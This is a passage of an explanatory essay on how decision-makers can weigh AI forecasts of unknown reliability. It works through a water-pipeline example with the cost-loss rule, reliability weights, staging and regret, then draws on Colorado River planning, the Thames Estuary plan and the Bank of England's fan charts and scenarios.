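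The ForecastBench record also comes partly from systems other than AIRO's. OpenAI and Anthropic made all of AIRO's models, but neither company made any of the systems that the institute listed in July as level with superforecasters. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. That gap is small compared with the difference between forecasting a few months ahead and forecasting to 2050.

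AIRO's shortest forecasts look six months ahead, so the first will reach their deadline in March 2027. One that will be easy to check is the models' median forecast that the best AI model will score 176 on the Epoch index on 10 March. Early results will provide much weaker evidence about the catastrophe forecasts, because about 92% of the risk that AIRO gives for 2050 falls after 2030. If no catastrophe happens before 2031, that would favour a true risk of 0.47% for that period over one ten times as high by a factor of only 1.04.

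Forecasts of smaller harms should provide useful evidence sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts give a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. This implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031, about fifty times their figure for a catastrophe by 2030. A system that is badly wrong about smaller disasters would be hard to trust on larger ones, although getting the smaller ones right would not prove much about its forecasts of larger ones.

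For now AIRO only provides information, and no budget or law changes automatically when its figures change. Alexander thinks politicians will be hard to persuade to take forecasts seriously, but people who work on AI safety will be easier to persuade. If AI systems turn out to be good at forecasting AI, he expects their forecasts to quickly influence decisions about AI policy and grants.

### Horizon used and horizon scored

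The table compares each forecast's horizon with the longest horizon at which anyone has checked such forecasts against outcomes. The official's reservoir forecast would belong next to AIRO, but the official may commit the region's money for decades, while nobody has to build anything because of AIRO.

| Forecast | Horizon used | Horizon scored | Who decides | Informs or triggers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
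| European Centre's AI ensemble | 15 days | 15 days | National weather services | Informs |
| NOAA's global AI model | 16 days | 16 days | US forecasters | Informs |
| India's monsoon forecasts | Up to 4 weeks | Up to 4 weeks, with one monsoon a year | Farmers | Informs |
| Czech National Bank's nowcasts | Current quarter | Current quarter | The bank's board | Informs |
| European Central Bank's inflation model | Up to a year | One quarter in live use, one year in backtests | The Governing Council | Informs |
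| Retail sales models | Weeks to a year | 52 weeks, in backtests | Managers or ordering software | Can trigger orders |
| Start-ups trading on AI forecasts | Up to several months | Up to seven months, by the founders' own accounts | Traders or their software | Can trigger trades |
| Zillow's home purchases, 2018–2021 | Several months | Several months, mostly in calmer markets | Managers and pricing software | Came close to triggering purchases |
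| AIRO | Six months to 2100 | None yet for AIRO, weeks to months for similar models on other questions | Nobody in particular | Informs |

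## How should a decision depend on a forecast whose reliability is unknown?

A decision-maker usually needs to know only whether a forecast is reliable enough to change the decision, and a rough judgment of its reliability is often sufficient for that.

Suppose the official with the reservoir must also decide whether to build a pipeline linking one growing town to a larger water supply. The pipeline costs 1 unit, say £10 million. Without it, a shortage in the next twenty years would do 20 units of damage. The AI system gives a 12% chance of such a shortage, while only 3% of similar towns have had one over twenty years. As before, nobody has scored the system's twenty-year forecasts.

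### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a rule for deciding when a forecast justifies paying for protection. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes a user who will lose *L* if bad weather comes, unless they have already paid *C* for protection. If the chance of bad weather is *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average, so protection is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should buy it whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

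For the pipeline, *C*/*L* is 1/20, or 5%. The AI's forecast of 12% is above this threshold and the base rate of 3% is below it, so the official should build if the forecast is right but not if the base rate is.

The AI's reliability matters here only because the threshold falls between the two figures. If a shortage did 5 units of damage, the threshold would be 20% and neither figure would justify the pipeline. If it did 50 units, the threshold would be 2% and both would justify it. Before worrying about a system's track record, an official should check whether the decision depends on it.

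The rule takes the probability as given. Weather services can check their probabilities, and Richardson measures a forecast's value by how much money it saves users compared with relying on the average climate. Nobody can calculate those savings for twenty-year AI forecasts, so the official needs another way to decide how much to trust the 12%.

### How much weight the forecast deserves

The reliability weight *w* combines the two figures into a working probability:

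*p* = *w* × 12% + (1 − *w*) × 3%.

This reaches the 5% threshold at *w* = 2/9, or about 0.22, so the official only has to judge whether the weight is above or below that.

The figure is low because failing to build when the AI is right wastes much more than building when the base rate is right. If the base rate is right, going without the pipeline costs 0.6 on average (3% of 20), so building it wastes 0.4. If the AI is right, going without costs 2.4, so failing to build wastes 1.4. The official should therefore build even if the AI is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

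In general, the weight at which the decision changes is (*C*/*L* − *b*) / (*f* − *b*), where *f* is the forecast and *b* the base rate. The base rate needs as much care as the forecast. If the official had chosen a different set of similar towns and found a base rate of 4%, this weight would fall to about 0.13. With a base rate of 2%, it would rise to 0.3.

One can reasonably argue for setting *w* to zero beyond the longest horizon at which anyone has scored the system. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be "counter-productive and sometimes dangerous" in a fast-changing world. Planners who rely on one forecast may end up with a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. An official who already wants the pipeline could also ask one AI system after another until one gives a high enough number, and a fixed cut-off would prevent this. American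 accounting rules use a similar cut-off for loan losses, requiring lenders to return to historical averages beyond the period they can reasonably forecast.

But giving the AI forecast zero weight means relying entirely on the 3%, which is also a forecast. That forecast depends on this town's next twenty years resembling other towns' past, which nobody has tested either. A cut-off also assumes that skill drops to zero immediately beyond the longest tested horizon.

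Others would give the forecast full weight, because the human forecasts it would replace are no better tested. Without the AI, the region's engineers or a consultant would estimate the risk, and hardly anyone has checked their twenty-year estimates against outcomes. The best AI systems have at least matched superforecasters when forecasting months ahead. An official who would decide to build based on an engineer's estimate of 12% but dismisses the same figure from an AI is applying a double standard.

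That complaint is fair, but it supports discounting the engineer's forecast too. If nobody knows how good either forecaster is at twenty years, that is a reason to treat them alike, but not to trust either completely. The AI carries an added danger because a popular system could make the same mistake in every region that uses it, while one engineer's mistake affects one region.

The remaining position is to discount the forecast more heavily as the horizon grows. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a weight of *e*^(−*kh*), where *h* is the horizon in years and *k* is how fast skill fades. With the post's illustrative value of *k* = 0.05, the weight is 0.78 at five years and 0.37 at twenty. For the pipeline, the weight at twenty years stays above 0.22 if the forecast loses less than about 7% of its remaining weight each year.

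Nobody has measured *k* for an AI system over decades. The post suggests estimating it from chains of scored forecasts in the same field, and keeping long commitments reversible until the forecasts have passed such tests. *k* probably varies by subject, since people's errors in 25-year political forecasts grew much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

The decision also depends on what the discount moves the forecast towards. The post multiplies the expected stakes by the weight, which moves them towards zero. For the pipeline, that would reduce the expected loss from 2.4 to about 0.9 (0.37 × 2.4), and the official would not build. Blending the forecast with the base rate instead gives a probability of 6.3% and an expected loss of about 1.3, so the official would build. Blending is the better method here because doubts about the AI are not evidence that the town is safe.

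Discounting is the most defensible of these positions, because the other two treat the system's reliability as known.

### Paying a little to wait

The official may have a third option besides building now or never building. For 0.1 units, the region could design the pipeline and secure the route, then build in five years only if the AI proves right.

Suppose *w* is the chance that the AI's 12% is right, and that the base rate is right otherwise. This assumption doesn't affect the choice between building now and never building, because the average probability is the same, but it does affect whether to wait. If the official simply believed that the true chance was 6%, they would learn nothing by waiting five years. Waiting can be worthwhile only if one of the two figures is wrong and the official will learn which.

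The expected costs are:

- Building now costs 1.
- Never building costs 20 × (0.03 + 0.09*w*) = 0.6 + 1.8*w*.
- Staging costs 0.1 + *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0.6 = 0.7 + 0.4*w*.

Staging costs the least for any *w*, the chance that the AI is right, between about 0.07 and 0.75. Two advisers who put that chance at 15% and 70% would therefore both choose staging. At *w* = 0.22, staging costs 0.79, while building now and never building each cost 1.

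Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost, given which forecast turns out to be right.

| Option | Cost if the base rate is right | Cost if the AI is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Never build | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Stage | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Staging has a regret of 0.1 in both cases, which is the loss added by preparing. If preparing added more than about 0.31, staging would not have the lowest total loss at any weight.

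### When waiting stops paying

The example generously assumes both that no shortage happens in the first five years and that by then the official can clearly see which forecast was right.

Suppose instead that a quarter of the risk falls in those five years, as it would if the risk were spread evenly over twenty, and that a pipeline built now would protect the town from the start. If the AI is right, waiting then adds an expected loss of 0.6. Or suppose the risk falls later, but the official's evidence in year five is misleading 20% of the time. The region will then sometimes build a pipeline it doesn't need and sometimes fail to build one it needs.

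| What happens | Weights at which staging is cheapest | Staging's largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No early losses, clear signal | 0.07 to 0.75 | 0.1 |
| A quarter of the risk comes early | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.7 |
| The signal is wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 to 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Both | None | 0.86 |

If losses come early, staging has a larger maximum regret than building now, which has a maximum regret of 0.4. Staging can still be the cheapest option if only one of the two assumptions fails, but it never is if both fail.

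The harder problem is finding a useful signal, because even if the AI is right, there is about a 97% chance of no shortage in the first five years. The official would therefore have to rely on an early indicator, such as water use per person, and a decent indicator may still not be enough. If it had an 80% chance of appearing when the AI is right and a 40% chance when it is wrong, staging would be cheapest only for weights between about 0.20 and 0.27.

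Waiting makes fairly good sense for the pipeline, because a shortage caused by a growing population is more likely in later years. It would make less sense for a flood wall, since a flood could come next winter.

### Choosing without a single weight

Some officials will not want to name a weight. Decision theorists call it ambiguity when a decision-maker can't settle on one probability, and they have proposed rules that need only a range of probabilities.

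One rule, formalized by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, is to choose the option with the best worst case. If *w* could be anything from 0 to 1, the highest expected costs are 1 for building now, 1.1 for staging and 2.4 for never building, so under this rule the official should build now. The drawback is that the choice depends on the most alarming forecast in the range, however doubtful it is, so anyone who could get a forecast well above 5% taken seriously could get the pipeline built.

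Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which for the pipeline is staging. Regret includes wasted money as well as damage, so an alarming forecast has less influence on the choice. But the choice does not depend on how likely each case is. An official who was 98% sure that the AI was wrong would save money by never building, yet minimax regret would still select staging.

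The answer also depends on whether the official compares two views of the risk, as the table does, or compares outcomes. With outcomes, building now would have a regret of 1 if there was no shortage, and never building would have a regret of 19 if there was one. Minimax regret would then favour building now over never building, whatever any forecaster said.

Britain uses this rule to decide how much electricity capacity to buy. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) compares possible amounts across a set of scenarios and recommends one by the "Least-Worst Regret" criterion. Buying too much wastes customers' money, and buying too little risks blackouts. In 2025 NESO added a risk premium to the result for the first time, with the support of the Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which advises the government. The panel's *2026 Report* explains that the premium became necessary because the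 analysis now has fewer scenarios and relies more on simulations of random events. Without it, this change of method would have made the recommendation less cautious even if the real risk had stayed the same.

The government also leaves itself a little room to adjust. For the winter of 2029/30, the energy department (DESNZ, 2026) decided to seek 39.4 gigawatts in an auction held about four years ahead and to keep back 1 gigawatt for a later auction. Staging the decision this way works because some power stations can commit at short notice.

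### Robust decision making

A pipeline with two possible risks is easy to analyse by hand, but real plans depend on dozens of uncertain things at once. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed robust decision making for what they call deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the results.

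Analysts simulate a candidate plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and calculate its regret in each. A computer then searches for the futures in which the plan does worst, and the analysts change the plan to cope with them and repeat the process. The goal is a plan that does reasonably well in nearly every future, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on a century of economic growth and pollution. A plan to stop pollution from rising relative to economic output looked robust at first. The computer then found a future in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times what it had in the past, and the plan ruined their economies. The researchers added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target if costs rose above 1% of output. The revised plan had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 new futures.

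They brought in probabilities only at this point. They calculated how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be for another plan to become the better choice, rather than asking experts how likely those futures were. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any future outside that group, for a combined chance of about 18%. Like the 0.22 for the pipeline, this threshold is useful because people who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is below 18%.

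An AI forecast is better used at this late stage than at the start. The official could design the water plan without it, then ask the AI, the engineers and anyone else whether the few futures in which the plan fails are likely enough to matter. A badly wrong answer could still lead to the wrong choice, but the official would be choosing between plans already found to work in many other futures.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams on the Colorado River, recently used methods of this kind on a problem much like the official's. Its rules for two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau says scientists have no agreed way to assign probabilities to the river's future flow. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how analysts tested each set of proposed rules on 400 possible sequences of river flow. Some came from climate models, and others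 from reshuffling the years of a severe drought in the late 1500s. They looked at how widely each proposal met its goals across these sequences and which conditions made it fail.

The analysts avoided probabilities, but they still had to judge what was likely when they decided which futures to leave out. Before choosing the last 150 sequences, they discarded 996 of the 5,600 candidates as too wet. They had a good reason, since they considered those high flows dubious.

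The method can also show that no plan is safe. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) warns that in very dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs.

### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive pathways extend the staged option to a series of decisions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) assumes that every measure eventually stops being good enough. A flood wall, for example, works until the sea has risen by a certain amount. The paper calls that limit the measure's tipping point, and the date it is reached depends on how fast the sea rises.

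Planners estimate the range of dates when each measure might stop working and identify which measures could follow it. They draw the possible routes like a subway map, where a line ends when a measure stops working and planners must switch to another. They then choose a first measure that leaves good routes open. They also choose signposts, which are things to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which the next measure must begin.

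Tying the decision to a trigger can make an AI forecast of unknown reliability more useful. The official can ask whether the town's water use will reach the trigger within the next year or two, rather than whether the town will run short by 2046. The shorter horizon is much closer to the one at which people have scored AI systems, and each answer adds to the system's track record on local water use.

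*Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), from England's Environment Agency, describes the plan that protects London from tidal floods as a set of pathways with a framework for switching between them. The agency reviews indicators such as the condition of flood defences every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The agency has not yet decided whether to upgrade the Thames Barrier or replace it.

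The first full review shows why triggers need a generous margin. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for improving defences upstream of the barrier is now 2050 instead of 2065. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan upgrades downstream from five years to between ten and fifteen. The decision about the barrier itself is now due by 2040 instead of 2050, so that a solution can be working by 2070. A trigger based on the old planning times could have come too late, even if the sea-level forecasts had been perfect.

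Adaptive planning is also hard to validate over long horizons. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They tested their own method on a water plan for the Rhine delta and concluded only that it deserved more testing. The Thames plan dates from 2012 and runs to the end of the century, so its successful reviews are also early results.

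### When caution becomes delay

Each of these methods gives an institution a respectable reason to put off the expensive part of a decision. Popper, Lempert and Bankes observe in *Shaping the Future* (2005) that people facing uncertainty often do nothing. A region that builds its pipeline in stages may be short of money or close to an election in year five, and decide to wait for better evidence.

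In the pipeline example, suppose the AI's forecast proves right but there is a chance *d* that the region still never builds. Staging's cost then rises from 1.1 to 1.1 + 1.4*d*. If *d* is above about 21%, staging has a larger maximum regret than building now. An official who thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that a future council will ignore the trigger therefore has a good argument for building today.

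The Colorado River shows that the danger is real. Governments agreed new measures in 2007, 2014, 2019 and 2024, and the reservoirs kept falling. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held less water than at any time since before Powell began to fill in 1963. It also sets up a ten-year framework under which the government expects to issue new operating rules every two years.

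Critics see this as a continuation of short-term crisis management. A statement quoted in The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years* asks for a clear long-term path instead of "year-to-year crisis management". Conservation groups in a comment published by Audubon (2026) had welcomed the analysis of deep uncertainty but said temporary crisis measures were not a workable long-term strategy.

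The two-year cycle lets the rules follow the river's actual flow, and the seven states that share the river had failed to agree on anything longer. But its triggers are weaker than those Haasnoot and colleagues had in mind. If forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet, for example, the framework requires consultation about possible further action. Consultation is easier to agree on in advance than a specific cut in water deliveries, but it postpones the hardest argument until there is the least time to resolve it.

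An institution can reduce the risk of drift by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. The region could set aside the money for the pipeline now and arrange for construction to start automatically in year five unless the evidence is clearly against it. This will sometimes produce an unnecessary pipeline, but that is usually the better mistake, because it wastes 0.4, while failing to build a pipeline the town needs costs 1.4.

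Some harms may also be irreversible, and the first clear evidence of them could be the disaster itself, so waiting for that evidence makes little sense. The cost-loss rule often helps in these cases, because a very large loss makes the threshold for acting very low. If a shortage would destroy the town, a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold for building a 1-unit pipeline would be 0.1%. The base rate alone would then justify building it, so the official would not need to trust the AI.

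People can abuse the same arithmetic to justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough loss, however unlikely. *When Decay Meets Stakes* acknowledges this and recommends measures that help under many different views of the future. Fixing leaks in the town's pipes, for example, saves water whether or not a shortage is coming.

Protective measures can also be irreversible. Building the reservoir would permanently flood a valley, while a region can recover from most water shortages. The official therefore has more reason to wait for evidence about the reservoir than about the pipeline, as long as the region starts fixing its leaks in the meantime.

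## What did central banks learn from publishing fan charts?

The 6% forecast for the reservoir would be easier to use if it came with a realistic margin of error. Central banks have published margins of error with their forecasts for about thirty years. These margins were fairly accurate in calm periods but badly wrong when something new happened.

The best-known fan chart is the Bank of England's, which surrounds a forecast with shaded bands that widen with the horizon. Each band holds a stated share of the probability. Aikman and Barwell write in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of essays by economists who follow the Bank, that the Bank has used the chart in its current form since February 1996.

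The Bank introduced the fan chart because a single line suggested more precision than its forecasts had. Interest rates take time to affect inflation, so the Bank has to act on a forecast and consider how that forecast might be wrong. If inflation will most likely be 2% but could easily be much higher, the right interest rate is higher than if the risks are balanced.

### How to build a fan chart

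For each future date, the Bank started with the most likely value, or mode, based on its models and the judgement of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets interest rates. It then chose a spread based on its forecast errors over roughly the past ten years, and widened it when the committee felt unusually uncertain. Finally, it added a skew, which made the fan wider on the side where the committee saw more risk.

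Statisticians call the resulting curve a two-piece normal distribution. It joins half of one bell curve to half of another at the mode *m*, with a spread of *s*₁ below the mode and *s*₂ above it. Its density is

*f*(*x*) = *A* × exp[−(*x* − *m*)² / (2*s*₁²)] when *x* ≤ *m*,

*f*(*x*) = *A* × exp[−(*x* − *m*)² / (2*s*₂²)] when *x* > *m*,

where *A* = √(2/π) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂), which makes the total probability 1. The chance of an outcome above the mode is *s*₂ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂), and the mean is *m* + √(2/π) × (*s*₂ − *s*₁).

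Suppose the mode for inflation is 2%, the lower spread is 0.5 percentage points and the upper spread is 1.0 percentage point. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 1/1.5, or two-thirds, and the mean is 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 2.4%. A 90% band that leaves out 5% at each end runs from about 1.3% to 3.8%.

The Bank's governor must write a public letter to the government if inflation misses the 2% target by more than one percentage point. On this curve, the chance of inflation above 3% is about 21% and the chance of it falling below 1% is 1.5%, although the most likely outcome is exactly on target.

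Barwell argues in his own essay that the committee should set interest rates by the mean, because the mean takes every possible outcome into account. To bring the mean down to 2% in this example, the committee would have to aim for a mode of about 1.6%. So the skew can change the decision, but it is the hardest part of the chart to justify. If the committee had chosen an upper spread of 0.75 instead of 1.0, the mean would be 2.2%, and the committee could hardly tell from ten years of past errors which spread was right.

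### How the bands compared with outcomes

The early bands seem to have been too wide. Kate Barker, who sat on the MPC from 2001 to 2010, recalls in Aikman and Barwell's collection that the economist Ken Wallis criticised them in the early 2000s as too wide and biased. The financial crisis then produced outcomes that the charts had shown as fairly improbable, and Barker took part in a decision during the crisis to widen the fans. She adds that, while she was a member, it never seemed appropriate to announce that the committee had become less uncertain.

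Bands based on ten years of forecast errors reflect how unpredictable those years were, so they will tend to be too wide if the next few years are calmer and too narrow if they are more volatile.

A much larger failure came after the pandemic. UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the bands the Bank of England had published a year earlier. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) scores the central forecasts, not the bands, but it shows that past errors were a poor guide to later ones. The table gives the typical error of the inflation forecasts in percentage points, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

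| Period | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

If the Bank had based its one-year fan on the 2015–19 errors alone, a 90% band would have extended about one point either side of the forecast (1.645 × 0.6). If the later errors followed a normal curve with a typical size of 3.7 points, that band would have held only about 21% of outcomes. The Bank's actual bands drew on about ten years of errors and the committee's judgement, so they may have been wider. Inflation still rose far outside them.

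The errors were also mostly in the same direction. In 2022–25, outcomes were on average 3.9 points above the forecasts made two years earlier. Several consecutive forecasts missed the same surge in prices, so they should not count as separate mistakes.

The Bank had a reasonable excuse for the error in its central forecast, which takes the path of energy prices from financial markets. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a current member of the MPC, argues that the Bank's models would have predicted much of the rise in inflation if they had been given the later path of energy and other global prices. The excuse is weaker for the bands, because bands based on past errors should cover energy surprises too, but those errors didn't include a surprise that large.

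The Bank of England compared its forecasting record over 2015–25 with those of three statistical and economic models and of outside forecasters. For inflation two and three years ahead, all of them had errors of about the same size, so using a different forecaster would not have made the Bank's forecasts much more accurate.

The pandemic also raised the question of whether to count its forecast errors. Over 2015–25, the typical error in forecasting economic growth a year ahead was 5.1 points, compared with 0.5 in 2015–19 and 1.5 in 2022–25. A 90% band based on the 5.1 would extend more than eight points either side of the forecast and be almost useless to readers in an ordinary year. The Bank now leaves out the pandemic errors when it sets the width of its fans. This is sensible for a three-year forecast, but over twenty years another exceptional event is quite likely, and a band that excludes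 such events will be too narrow.

### Bernanke's case for scenarios

In 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) made twelve recommendations, including one to eliminate the fan charts. Bernanke thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and received little public attention. He also called their construction "uncomfortably ad hoc" because the committee's changes to the width and skew had little basis in data.

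He wanted the Bank to publish scenarios alongside its central forecast. A scenario shows what would happen under a different assumption about something important, such as the price of gas or how workers respond to higher prices. The Bank can therefore use scenarios to explain why it might change interest rates, whereas a fan chart combines every source of uncertainty into one set of bands.

Barker agreed that the charts had probably outlived their time. She noted that very wide fans can make less informed readers think the Bank doesn't know what it is doing. But she thought a better fan chart could still show how uncertain the effects of a known shock were, and that scenarios would be less adaptable for this purpose.

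Other economists saw problems with scenarios. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the MPC, said that choosing among the huge number of possible scenarios is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan. Barwell objected that scenarios without probabilities can illustrate the risks around the most likely outcome but can't be averaged to give a mean. He accepted that the mean and the skew are very hard to estimate, but thought the Bank should put more effort into estimating them.

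Aikman could not see how anyone would test scenarios against outcomes, and this is the objection that matters most for AI forecasts. With a fan chart, people can check over a long period whether outcomes fall inside the bands as often as they should, and the Bank used to do this routinely. But if the Bank publishes one scenario with 3% inflation and another with 6%, and inflation turns out to be 4.5%, neither scenario was wrong, because the Bank never said how likely either was.

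Checking a fan chart's accuracy takes years. Suppose the Bank publishes a 90% band for inflation one year ahead every quarter for ten years. About 36 of the 40 outcomes should fall inside. But each forecast shares most of its year with the next one, so the 40 results amount to only about ten independent tests. Even if the bands were perfectly calibrated, three or more of ten independent outcomes would fall outside about 7% of the time. Ten years contain only about three separate periods for testing forecasts made three years ahead.

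One economist who did not contribute to the collection told its editors that the way the Bank presented its forecasts had not caused the inflation of 2021–23. The economist argued that the Bank had misjudged the economy and would have acted on those judgements whether it published fan charts or scenarios. This is probably right. Presentation has less effect on whether a forecaster makes a mistake than on how quickly others can find it and how well they are prepared for it.

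### The 2026 experiment

According to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*, the Bank of England said it accepted all of Bernanke's recommendations. Aikman and Barwell write that the Bank promised, more cautiously, to consider them in depth. In April 2026 the Bank went further than Bernanke had proposed and published scenarios with no central forecast.

The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios because a war in the Middle East had sharply raised energy prices and nobody knew how long the war would last. In Scenario A, energy prices fell back as markets expected and weak demand prevented any further rise in wages and prices. In Scenario B, energy stayed expensive for longer and had a modest effect on wages. In Scenario C, energy prices rose much further and set off a stronger and more lasting rise in wages and other prices. The Bank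 did not choose any of them as its central projection.

Taylor likes scenarios because they are flexible and easy to understand, show how policymakers would respond in different circumstances, and avoid the false precision of a single path. But he argues that they can't replace a central forecast, because households, firms and investors still need to know what the Bank considers most likely. If the Bank doesn't tell them, markets and commentators will supply their own forecasts.

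Taylor also argues that the Bank had not really done without a central forecast, because its staff need a baseline to modify when they build a scenario. He calculated what the usual method would have produced in April and called the result Scenario T, which fell between Scenarios A and B. He thinks the bands also remain: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there."

Without probabilities, readers could easily misjudge the April scenarios. Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 was 2.9% in scenario A, 3.2% in B and 5.6% in C. A reader who treated the three as equally likely would expect 3.9% on average. But Taylor says that A and B were reasonably central, while the energy prices in C were at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets considered possible. A reader who knew this might give C a 10% chance and split the rest evenly, which would lower the average to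 3.3%.

The three scenarios also varied the energy shock and the response of wages and prices at the same time. Three levels of each gave nine possible combinations, and the Bank had published three. A reader who expected a large energy shock but a weak response from wages could not find that combination in the report.

The Bank of England's next *Monetary Policy Report* (July 2026) restored the central forecast. It also included two scenarios and, despite Bernanke's advice, fan charts. The November 2026 edition kept this format. The table shows the inflation rate each report gave for one year ahead.

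| Report | Lowest scenario | Central projection | Highest scenario | Fan chart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 2.9% | None | 5.6% | No |
| July 2026 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% | Yes |
| November 2026 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% | Yes |

In the new fans, the committee no longer uses the skew to express its view of the risks. In November, the width came from forecast errors between 2004 and mid-2026, excluding the pandemic. The committee now expresses its judgement through the scenarios and the text. This answers one of Taylor's complaints, that the old charts mixed statistics about past performance with ad hoc judgements.

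It also means a reader who looks only at the fan can be misled. In July the committee thought inflation was more likely to be above the central projection than below it, but the fan was not meant to show this.

Bank of England staff have also developed a way to compare the spread of the scenarios with a reference probability distribution. The Bank used it to help choose the July scenarios, though it doesn't assign probabilities to them.

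The months since July show how hard it is to judge a scenario. In July's adverse scenario, inflation peaked at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027. Just over three months later, in November, the Bank's central projection for that quarter had passed that peak, at around 5%. The July scenarios may still have been well chosen, because the Bank had said that even higher inflation was possible, though less likely. The July fan chart is easier to test, since inflation in that quarter will either fall inside its 90% band or not.

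April's Scenario C looks more useful now than it may have at the time. A firm that used it to plan for 5.6% inflation in mid-2027 is better prepared for 5% than one that planned only for Scenarios A and B. A fan chart could have shown that 5% inflation was possible, but not that a long energy shock was the most likely cause.

### The Federal Reserve's ranges

The US Federal Reserve bases the width of its forecast ranges more strictly on past errors than the Bank of England traditionally did. Members of the Fed's rate-setting committee submit their own forecasts, and the Fed publishes a range around the median. The range extends above and below the median by the average error of several government and private forecasters over the past twenty years, so it should contain about 70% of outcomes if future errors resemble past ones.

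Committee members also report whether they think uncertainty is higher or lower than usual and which way the risks lean. The Fed publishes these answers separately and does not use them to set the width of the range, so anyone with the past forecasts can reproduce the range, and no member can narrow it to look more confident.

This doesn't protect the range from a new kind of shock. A forecast of 2% inflation one year ahead would have a range of 1.4% to 2.6% based on the Bank of England's typical error for 2015–19, but −1.7% to 5.7% based on its typical error for 2022–25. Using a longer history makes such jumps in the range smaller, but it would not have shown in 2021 that a surge larger than any in the record was coming.

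The Fed's method also helps with new forecasters because it does not require their own past errors. A committee member who joined last month has no record, but the Fed can still use other forecasters' past errors at the same horizon to put a reasonable range around the committee's forecasts.

### What this means for AI forecasts

An AI developer can draw a fan chart out to 2046, but has no record of errors in twenty-year forecasts on which to base its width. Extrapolating from errors at shorter horizons is risky. In 2015–19 the Bank's typical error was no larger three years ahead than one year ahead, probably because the economy was calm and the Bank's own policy kept bringing inflation back to 2%. Extending that pattern would have suggested that inflation in the distant future was as easy to forecast as next year's. Eighteen months of test results for an AI system could be just as misleading.

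It is also unsafe to base the width of the bands on the AI system's own stated uncertainty. Time-series models that build long forecasts from their own predictions tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and so did language models forecasting in the simulated world of *Freeciv*. Central banks at least started from forecasters' actual past errors when they set their bands.

A better option is to use human forecasters' past errors in predicting the same quantity, as the Fed does. Water companies have been forecasting demand for decades, so the region may still have old forecasts. Suppose the AI system expects demand of 90 million litres a day in 2046, and the existing supply is 100 million. If errors follow a normal curve, the system's 6% chance of a shortage implies a typical error of about 7% of the forecast. If the official finds that the region's past twenty-year forecasts had a typical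 error of 15%, the chance of a shortage would instead be about 23%.

The official should not simply replace 6% with 23%, because the AI system may forecast better than the old engineers did, and a handful of old forecasts is a small sample. But the developer would then have to explain why the system's errors should be half the size of people's, which is more useful to discuss than whether 6% sounds right. If the archives contain no old forecasts, the official will have to treat any twenty-year band as a judgement, not a measurement.

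Scenarios are still useful where there is no error history. The official can use them to see what would have to happen for the region to run short, such as a new factory or several dry years, without estimating the odds. But a developer who offers only scenarios can never be shown to be wrong, so an institution that wants to learn which systems to trust should also ask for probabilities.

Taylor suggests the Bank could give some guidance on how likely its scenarios are. The simplest way to make such guidance testable is to turn the scenarios into ranges that cover every possible outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of inflation below 3%, a 35% chance of inflation between 3% and 5%, and a 15% chance of inflation above 5%. Another gives 20%, 50% and 30% for the same ranges. If inflation turns out to be 4.5%, the squared errors across the three ranges add up to 0.70 for the first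 forecaster and 0.38 for the second, so the second did better because its total error is lower.

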